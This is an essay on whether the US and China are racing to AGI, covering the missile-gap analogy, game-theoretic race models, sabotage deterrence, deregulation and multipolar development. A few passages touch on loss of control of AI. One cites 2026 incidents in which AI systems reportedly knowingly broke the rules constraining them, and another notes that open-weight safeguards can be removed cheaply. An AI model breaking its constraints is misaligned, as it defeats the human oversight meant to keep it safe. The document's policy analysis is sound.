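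### How a false belief could start a real race

Even if China is not racing to AGI, the security dilemma could push it to start. If Washington wrongly believes that Beijing is racing, it may speed up its own development and restrict chip sales. Beijing then responds by building its own chips and supporting its own laboratories, which Washington takes as proof that Beijing was already racing.

The "missile gap" of the Cold War is a good example. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that it could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev added to the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In September 1961, partly because of photographs from the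 first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the United States was in fact ahead.

By then Kennedy had already sped up American missile programmes, and the United States later deployed 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders faced a real and growing disadvantage. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for it. The Soviet Union then built intercontinental missiles so quickly that it passed the American total around the end of the decade. The Soviets would probably have built many of these missiles anyway, so the false belief did not create the arms race by itself. But it gave both sides reasons to build more missiles and build them faster.

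Lovely compares the AGI race to the missile gap. The comparison is useful, but the alleged mistake about China may last longer because it concerns intentions, which satellites cannot observe. Americans in 1960 were wrong about how many missiles the Soviets had, and satellite images could correct that error.

The chip industry offers the best evidence that something similar is already happening. Chan says two rounds of American restrictions, under the first Trump administration and then under Biden, "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent. Edelman wonders whether the restrictions strengthened economic nationalists in Beijing who might otherwise have struggled to win support for such expensive projects. But China had already set out in 2014 to become a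 leading chipmaker by 2030. The restrictions seem to have accelerated an existing ambition, much as the missile gap did.

Talk of a race can also weaken people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said there that the plan's opening line about a race made it very hard for advocates of safety guardrails to make their case. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how rhetoric alone could push Beijing towards racing.

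Triolo worries about a more dangerous response, that Beijing might be provoked into acting against Taiwan if it came to believe American companies were close to AGI using chips from the island. This could happen even if AGI were not close or decisive, as long as Chinese leaders thought it was.

### The evidence that China is racing

Some Chinese developers do say that AGI is their goal. Chan (2026), in *China is running multiple AI races*, names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to the general pattern. Wu told an Alibaba conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. DeepSeek and Alibaba are two of China's most important AI developers, so calling them exceptions is a little strange. The argument that China is not racing is much stronger for the government than for the companies,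 which can race without the government telling them to.

China may also be pursuing AGI by a different method. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think that true AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes how that city exposes AI to real-world problems to support China's progress towards general AI. If Zhu and Yao are right, the work on robots that Chan counts as a separate race could be part of a race to AGI. Evidence that China is not copying the American approach is therefore not enough to show that it has a different goal.

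The chip programme is similarly ambiguous. It is clearly a national priority, and Chan himself calls it "Manhattan Project-like". A country preparing to race for superintelligence would want its own supply of advanced chips, but so would a country that needed them for phones, cars and ordinary AI services and whose rival had just cut off its supply.

Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, there have been more signs that China's leadership is taking AGI more seriously. That April, ChinaTalk published a debate between an imaginary "Believer" and "Skeptic" on whether China was racing. It judged the Skeptic's case stronger but conceded that DeepSeek had brought more high-level meetings and investment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. In 2026,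 the Five-Year Plan referred to AGI, and Beijing was reported to be considering export restrictions on China's most advanced models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions the reports of possible restrictions but adds that the heads of Chinese laboratories felt no government pressure to close their models.

These signs suggest that Beijing increasingly treats AI as a strategic asset. They are much weaker evidence that it expects superintelligence, because governments also protect technologies they consider merely valuable. Public evidence from 2026 does not show that China's top leaders share the belief, common in Silicon Valley, that superintelligence is near and that the first country to build it will rule.

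### Unwilling or unable

A government might not build a vast AGI project because it has no interest in AGI, or because it wants such a project but lacks the chips. Most of the evidence about Chinese spending fits both explanations. Better evidence would come from decisions that a shortage of chips cannot explain.

One such decision is how China uses the chips it already has. A country that was desperate for AGI but short of compute would probably concentrate its chips in one or two companies. So far China has left them spread among many competing developers and uses, which suggests that the government is not fully committed. Triolo suggests watching for a decision by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, to steer compute to one or two favoured companies.

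Secrecy is also informative, because a government can impose it even when it is short of chips. Rendall and colleagues note that AI development does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A government that expected a model to bring lasting dominance would be unlikely to let companies publish its weights. But Chinese developers are behind, so the weights they publish give their American rivals fairly little. It would be stronger evidence that China is not racing for dominance if a Chinese company took the lead and Beijing still let it release its best model.

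Another test is how the largest Chinese developers use extra compute as chips become easier to get. Huawei expects to produce 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and Washington has allowed some Nvidia H200 sales. If the developers put most of the extra compute into bigger training runs, the shortage was probably holding them back. Using it mainly to serve factories and consumers would suggest a real difference in priorities. This evidence would need careful interpretation, because AI agents take a lot of compute to run and a company can serve customers to fund later AGI research.

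The two explanations support different American policies. If China is unable to race, export controls may be preventing a close contest, and relaxing them could start one. If it is unwilling, the controls prevent less and risk persuading it to race. China may also be unwilling partly because it is unable. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on compute and AGI would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is why they have chosen other goals, a large supply of domestic chips could lead them to reconsider.

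## The view that a race defeats both sides

Some researchers think that the United States and China would both lose a race to superintelligence, whichever finished first. Precautions take time, so a developer in a hurry is more likely to build a system it cannot control, which would endanger both countries. The race could also lead to war before either country finished it. This argument applies whether or not China is racing today, so if it is right, a race that the United States started by misreading China's intentions would be as dangerous as one that China wanted.

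Even if both governments accepted this view, each might still race for fear that the other would. Researchers have studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. They disagree about whether the two countries can avoid a race, mostly because they make different assumptions about how large the danger is and how much a second racer adds to it.

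### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. There are n teams, each with a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

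A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When µ is large, a team gains little by giving up safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to it, so it expects to gain εse/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it wins, which happens 1/n of the time, so it expects to lose ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 −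 µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

The formulas are longer when teams know their own capability or everybody's. For some sample values, they give these risks of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
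| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI developers, so these are not forecasts, but the direction of the effects is informative. Risk rises with enmity and falls as skill matters more. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats a large field.

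More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. When they know everything, the most capable team always wins, and it keeps a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.1, its safety level is only 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Two hostile rivals that are nearly level and can see each other's progress are therefore in about the worst position in the model. A wider lead would reduce the risk, as supporters of an American lead say, but so would less hostility.

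This conflicts less than it seems to with Kreps's argument that governments would be safer if they could observe one another's progress. Every team in the model has to race, so a team can use information only to work out how much safety it must give up to win. Real governments could also use it to check that a rival was keeping a promise to hold back. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

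The model also limits how bad a disaster can be. A disaster counts as 0 and a team's own success as 1, so a team can never lose more in a disaster than winning is worth. At full enmity, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's victory. Many people would say that human extinction is much worse than Chinese or American dominance. The model explains well why racers neglect safety, but it cannot show whether a government would choose to race.

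### An example with two countries

An example with invented numbers shows how that choice depends on the risk. Two countries can each race or hold back. Winning is worth 10, joint restraint is worth 6 to each country, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to each. A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. Let p1 be the risk of catastrophe if one country races and p2 the risk if both do.

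A country that races alone can expect 10(1 − p1) − 100p1, or 10 − 110p1. The country that holds back gets 0 if all goes well and −100 if it does not, so it can expect −100p1. If both race, each wins half the time and can expect 5(1 − p2) − 100p2, or 5 − 105p2.

| Risk of catastrophe | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back while the other races | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
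| p1 = 2%, p2 = 3% | 6 | 7.8 | −2 | 1.85 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p1 = 5%, p2 = 8% | 6 | 4.5 | −5 | −3.4 | Assurance game |
| p1 = 5%, p2 = 20% | 6 | 4.5 | −5 | −16 | Restraint is always best |

If the risk is 2 per cent with one racer and 3 per cent with two, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does (7.8 beats 6, and 1.85 beats −2). Both therefore race and get 1.85 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. Risks of 5 and 8 per cent produce an *assurance game*, in which each country does better by holding back if it trusts its rival to do the same (6 beats 4.5), and by racing if it expects its rival to race (−3.4 beats −5). If the risk with two racers rises to 20 per cent, joining the race is so dangerous that a country should hold back even if its rival does not.

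A country is tempted to break joint restraint when 10 − 110p1 is greater than 6, which is when p1 is below (10 − 6)/(10 + 100), or about 3.6 per cent. If the payoff from a catastrophe were −1,000 instead of −100, this threshold would fall to about 0.4 per cent. It would also fall if joint restraint were worth more, for example if countries could still profit from ordinary AI.

This threshold does not include the value of losing, because a country confident that its rival will hold back has no reason to think about losing. Fear of losing matters only when a country expects its rival to race. It then races too if p2 is below (5 + 100p1)/105, which is about 9.5 per cent when p1 is 5 per cent. A large p2 does not always produce mutual restraint. With p1 at 2 per cent and p2 at 10 per cent, each country wants to race only if the other does not. Game theorists call this "chicken", and whichever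 country commits to racing first has the advantage.

### When restraint is in a country's interest

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. The first country to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability x, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

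If only one country accelerates, its chance of coming first rises from one half to 1 − x, where x is the slower country's chance of winning. If coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B, the faster country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here has the same structure as the assurance game. For example, if coming first is worth 10 more than coming second and the slower country would still win one time in five, the dividing line is a shared cost of 3. Abraham and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma, despite their report's title.

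The RAND result depends on the cost c being the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival has accelerated, a country bears the full cost anyway, so it loses nothing more by joining in. Mutual racing is therefore always an equilibrium in this model, however large the danger. In the invented example, a country can do best by holding back alone, because a second racer can add to the risk. RAND's assumption is reasonable if the danger comes from a single reckless project. If it comes from the pressure that close rivals put on each other, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, two racers should be considerably more dangerous than one. Abraham and her co-authors accept that this would change the game.

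They also assume that somebody will certainly build AGI, so their countries choose how fast to go but not whether to go. In a longer version, the countries choose again in each round, and with probability p AGI does not arrive in that round. They meanwhile earn returns from ordinary AI: C each if both keep the baseline pace, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country has to stick to one strategy throughout, joint restraint is stable when

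((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

While AGI is far off, p is close to 1 and the left side is close to zero, so the outcome depends on the interim returns. The prize for coming first counts for more as AGI gets nearer, which is a reason to agree on restraint early. But agreeing early helps only if a steady pace earns more in the meantime than racing ahead (C greater than F). The reverse seems likely under commercial competition, because a company that releases a better model sooner can take its rivals' customers. Cooperation is easier if countries can punish a cheat by accelerating permanently. Then, while AGI is far off, countries can cooperate as long as joint restraint earns more than joint racing. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create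 conditions for cooperation.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that people who want to race should, by their own beliefs, be afraid of racing. It assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Secrecy would not solve this problem, because China would keep up if its spies got into an American project and would have more reason to attack if they couldn't. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The conditions for a decisive advantage also make loss of control more likely, because capabilities would have to jump faster than rivals could follow,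 leaving little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, so an American victory might not preserve American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, joint racing 1, and being left behind 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They therefore say that verification, meaning ways to check that the other side is keeping an agreement, can be far from perfect.

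That confidence depends on the assumption that being left behind is only slightly worse than a joint race. This assumption is hard to reconcile with their own premise that states see being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If being left behind had a payoff of −10, a government would need to be 58 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. In the invented example, with risks of 5 and 8 per cent, it would need to be about 52 per cent sure.

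The argument also works only against people who accept its premises. Aschenbrenner accepts them, so it is a serious problem for his case. But the Trump administration's case for market leadership does not depend on those premises.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further by allowing a catastrophe to be many times worse than losing. Its model gives a safe win a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of −C. Each country can pause, which removes the risk, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The outcome also depends on the gap between the countries, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how predictable the race is.

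If the two countries are level, the winner takes everything, and the race is fairly predictable, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both countries race. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, they are in an assurance game. In the invented example, the catastrophe was ten times as bad as a win was good, which would be enough for a voluntary pause here. When the race is less predictable, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a racer is less sure that hurrying will help it win.

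The problem changes when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both moved at the same speed. The leader would then pause once C passes about 1.4, even if its rival kept racing. But the country behind would keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, because the leader's pause is its chance to overtake. This result is more awkward for American advocates of restraint than the result for two equal countries. American AI systems are some months ahead, so the model suggests that Washington would have an interest in pausing before Beijing did.

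The result depends on catastrophe being seen as very harmful and on the 15 per cent risk. The risk figure is a judgement based on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. Trump rescinded that order after taking office in 2025. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

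Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a formal model in an October 2026 paper. The "triple risk" of their title is that a country could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. Their conclusion depends mainly on the last of these, because a loss of control would harm every country and no lead protects against it. Leonard Dung co-wrote both this paper and the one by Roussel, so the papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.

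Proponents of this view also describe a danger that exists even without hostility. If several developers each judge for themselves whether a system is safe, the least cautious one decides for everyone, a problem researchers call the "unilateralist's curse". In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that do not mind who wins take no risks because they all know exactly how dangerous their choices are. Friendly developers who disagree about the danger could still cause a disaster.

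Rival countries have a reason to share safety methods, because each would be at risk if another lost control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Similar cooperation on AI would make a race less dangerous without requiring either country to slow down.

### Sabotaging the leader

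Countries might also deter each other from racing without any agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that built superintelligence would either keep control of it and threaten its rivals, or lose control and threaten everyone, so its rivals would want to stop it in either case.

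They could begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The threat deters racing by lowering its expected value. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone was worth 7.8 and joint restraint 6. If sabotage would leave the racer with 0, any chance of it above about 23 per cent makes joint restraint the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that mutual deterrence slows both countries down, whereas a racer tries to slow its rival and speed itself up.

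Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can see an attack coming and is sure that it can retaliate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) holds that deterrence by sabotage would similarly be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could reliably disrupt it. Developers can undermine the second condition by improving their security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. This is a drawback of relying on sabotage, because better security against theft is otherwise one of the few measures that both hawks and safety researchers want.

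It is also uncertain whether anyone would carry out the threat. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer such doubts by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage.

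Both positions could be right at different times. A government might ignore a rival's progress for years and then panic, which would be an especially dangerous form of deterrence. No event as clear as a missile launch marks the point at which an ordinary AI project becomes a threatening one. Each side would have to guess when the other was about to reach that point, and a wrong guess could lead to an attack on a project that posed no immediate threat.

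### Deregulation as a way of racing

Even a government that builds no AI itself can reduce safety by removing rules that its companies have to follow. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums up its reasoning as "win first, tidy up later". If each country weakens its rules because it fears the other will get ahead, both could end up less safe without either getting further ahead.

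Abiri argues that deregulation makes strategic sense only if three assumptions hold: that a lead gained through it would last, that safety rules slow innovation, and that the extra speed improves national security overall. He rejects all three. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors and can push companies towards better products, as environmental standards did for electric cars. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. AI rules could have different effects, particularly if a regulator can delay a release for months.

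His argument about security is the strongest. Weaker rules would make it easier for criminals and terrorists to use AI for cyberattacks and, in time, biological weapons. A country that deregulates would suffer much of this harm itself, so it has a reason to keep such rules even if its rival does not. Slowing down the most advanced research is much harder to sustain, because the country that does so bears the disadvantages alone but shares the benefits with others.

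The evidence of deregulation is stronger for the United States than for China. Besides Trump's repeal of the Biden order, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025 but did not pass one. OpenAI told the government that state rules could harm competitiveness and national security. In 2023, China dropped a proposal to require companies to obtain a licence before releasing generative AI, but it kept strict content rules, security assessments and a duty to register algorithms. "Mutually assured" therefore overstates the similarity, because China softened a draft while the United States abandoned existing policy.

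### Why governments might race anyway

People who expect a race can accept all the mathematics, because the models depend on what leaders believe. With the invented payoffs, a government that puts p1 at 1 per cent will race even if the true figure is 10 per cent. Trump's dismissal of his critics' warnings suggests that his estimate is very low. Rendall and his co-authors expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They see one benefit in this, since a government that does not believe in superintelligence will not start a war to prevent it.

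They also cite AI security incidents disclosed in 2026 as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. These incidents make it hard to argue that superintelligence poses no risk, but they cannot show whether the risk is 2 per cent or 20 per cent, and the right choice in the example depends on which figure is correct.

The two governments may also disagree about the risks. If Washington puts them at 2 and 3 per cent and Beijing puts them at 5 and 8, Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer joint restraint, but it expects Washington to race and so races too. A race can therefore start if either government is sceptical. Abraham and her co-authors assume that both countries see the same risks, which they list as a limit of their model. Experts are too divided to settle the disagreement. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers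 saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, so leaders on either side can find specialists who agree with them.

Even leaders who take the danger seriously may think that losing the race is nearly as bad as losing control of AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the example, if losing were worth −50 instead of 0, a country facing a racing rival would race too, even with p1 at 5 per cent and p2 at 20, because it could expect −36 from racing and −52.5 from holding back. It would still prefer joint restraint if it could count on its rival. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar case, in which a United States government concerned only with its own survival would build superintelligence because it sees a 10 per cent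 risk of losing control of it but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not.

Governments are not single decision-makers, either. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party may care more about winning elections than about the country's long-term interest. A company that races collects most of the profit if it succeeds but bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. The people who decide could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even when their countries are in an assurance game.

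Restraint in an assurance game depends on trust, and many advocates of racing think that nobody could check whether a rival was holding back. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay that disputes the case for racing, quotes one advocate who thinks that compliance with any treaty would be "near-impossible to enforce" and that the winner takes all. Rendall and his co-authors share some of this doubt. They question whether states would accept the monitoring that an agreement needs, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors would have much more trouble finding such a project than one that needed an enormous data centre.

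## The view that many developers will reach the frontier

Some analysts expect more governments and companies to build advanced AI of their own, because they no longer want to depend on American or Chinese suppliers and because AI is getting cheaper. They think this will soon make most game-theoretic models of an AI race, which have two players, and most political arguments about it, which concern two countries, out of date. If the analysts are right, neither the United States nor China could win control of the technology, and a deal between them would not be enough to restrain it.

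*How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, describes four trends that could lead to a multipolar AI market. Bego considers only the near term and does not cover AGI. She distinguishes between races to build the most advanced AI, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. A country can do well at spreading and using AI without being able to build a frontier model, and much of her evidence is about such countries.

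### Four trends that could add developers

Defence spending could give smaller AI industries the money and customers they lack. Cold War military contracts helped Silicon Valley grow, and Bego thinks technology clusters elsewhere could now grow in a similar way. Venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised an estimated $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024. In the EU, venture investment in dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses, rose by about 80 per cent in a year. The engineers this money attracts may later work for civilian companies, or start them. Some countries also have battlefield experience. Ukrainian developers test and revise their drones in combat, and Chatham House cites reports that these drones routinely outperform Western systems.

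A company that makes excellent drone software may be no closer to training a frontier model, which takes different data and far more compute. The United States also still invests about three times as much in defence technology as the European members of NATO combined. A worldwide boom in military AI could therefore leave the current leaders ahead.

Bego uses "patriotic tech" to mean the growing ties between AI companies and their governments, especially the armed forces. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed an open letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and Google limited its involvement. By 2026 several large American technology companies were openly taking part in such work. In a smaller country, these ties let the government direct scarce money and talent towards a few national companies. Israel has done this with some success. By some measures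 its AI industry ranks seventh in the world, although it ranks 97th in population.

The leaders could also lose foreign customers because of patriotic tech. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to email and other cloud services after the United States imposed sanctions on the court. That gives any foreign ministry that buys American software reason to worry. However, Washington and Beijing can support their companies with much larger budgets than any other government has, so the trend threatens the leaders' exports more clearly than their research.

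*Sovereign AI* means AI that a country controls itself, from the data centres to the models, at least for its most important uses. Bego thinks no country except possibly China can become completely self-sufficient, so most governments aim instead to reduce their dependence on others. European governments became more interested in sovereign AI in February 2025, when the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network during a dispute over minerals. In a March 2026 poll, 86 per cent of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington would suddenly restrict their access to important technology.

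Governments with this fear may pay what Bego calls a "sovereignty premium", accepting a more expensive or less advanced product from a supplier they trust. Eutelsat, a European satellite company, won new orders this way even though its network is far less mature than Starlink's. An AI developer with guaranteed government customers could survive for years while behind. Private companies will probably be less patient, particularly if their competitors are using better models. Guaranteed customers also give a developer less reason to reach the frontier, since they only ask for a product that is "good enough".

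Doubts about AI valuations matter because American companies need investors to keep funding frontier development. Deutsche Bank estimated in 2025 that the major AI companies would have to make up a shortfall of about $800 billion by 2028 to recoup their investments. If investors pulled back, cheap open models would become more attractive, and other countries could buy unused computing equipment and hire engineers for less. But Bego acknowledges that the richest incumbents could buy the same assets and emerge stronger. Governments might also rescue companies they consider strategically important. In August 2026 there was little sign of a financing crisis at the frontier. That month, the research group Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. A crash would increase the number of frontier developers mainly by slowing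 the leaders enough for others to catch up.

### Falling prices and free models

Even without a crash, AI is becoming much cheaper to use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

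The price falls fastest just after AI first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, and two years later it falls by less than 5-fold a year. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. Even the lower estimate implies a steep fall in price. Work that costs $1 million today would cost $40,000 in two years if prices fell 5-fold a year, and about $6,000 if they fell 13-fold.

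These are only the costs of running a model, and a developer also has to build one. OpenAI made both models in the example, so the price fell sharply without anyone else catching up. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because the leaders' own models are also rapidly getting cheaper.

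Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it and build on it as well as use it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. American companies increasingly use Chinese open-weight models, according to a report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November. The report's examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

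The chairs found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier, and that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. They want an American alternative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually had to spend $5 billion to remove. Models would be harder to find than radio masts, because companies can rename them and build them into other products. Three companies are too few to establish how common this is, and the chairs say that much of the use is hard to track. But these firms are large or sophisticated and could afford American models, which suggests that the appeal of the Chinese ones is real.

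Open weights can also give dangerous abilities to people who don't develop AI themselves. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Within weeks of that finding, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

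### Last year's frontier and this year's

A developer that always matches the best models of a year earlier improves as quickly as the leader, but its models are considerably weaker. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By comparison, the improvement from OpenAI's o1-mini to its o3, released seven months later, was about 10 points.

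Followers may also be relying on the leaders for much of their progress. The House chairs say that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. Companies in other countries then build on the Chinese models. If American developers prevented this distillation, or Beijing imposed the export restrictions it has reportedly considered, progress could slow for everyone further down the chain. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded, but those models will soon be out of date, and a company that depends on them is not an independent pole in AI development.

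The argument that only a few developers will stay at the frontier starts with the cost of staying there. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress". Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold. Some of this money goes on serving customers rather than training, but a newcomer would have to do both. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

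If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, its current annual rate of about $40 billion would reach $640 billion in two years. Very few companies or governments could pay that, and Anthropic might not be able to either, so this growth probably cannot last long. Once it slows, followers will have a better chance of catching up, unless the leaders' AI is by then improving itself fast enough to extend their lead without much more hardware. For now, last year's abilities are getting cheaper while the newest ones are getting more expensive to develop, so AI use can spread widely while the number of frontier developers stays small.

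### What other countries have built

The French company Mistral has the best claim to be a third pole. In October 2026 it introduced Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time. It released the weights at the end of the month (Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026)). The company describes the model as competitive with the world's strongest open models and well ahead of any other open-weight model from the United States or Europe. It claims that the model beats frontier models in a few areas, such as locating objects in images, but not overall.

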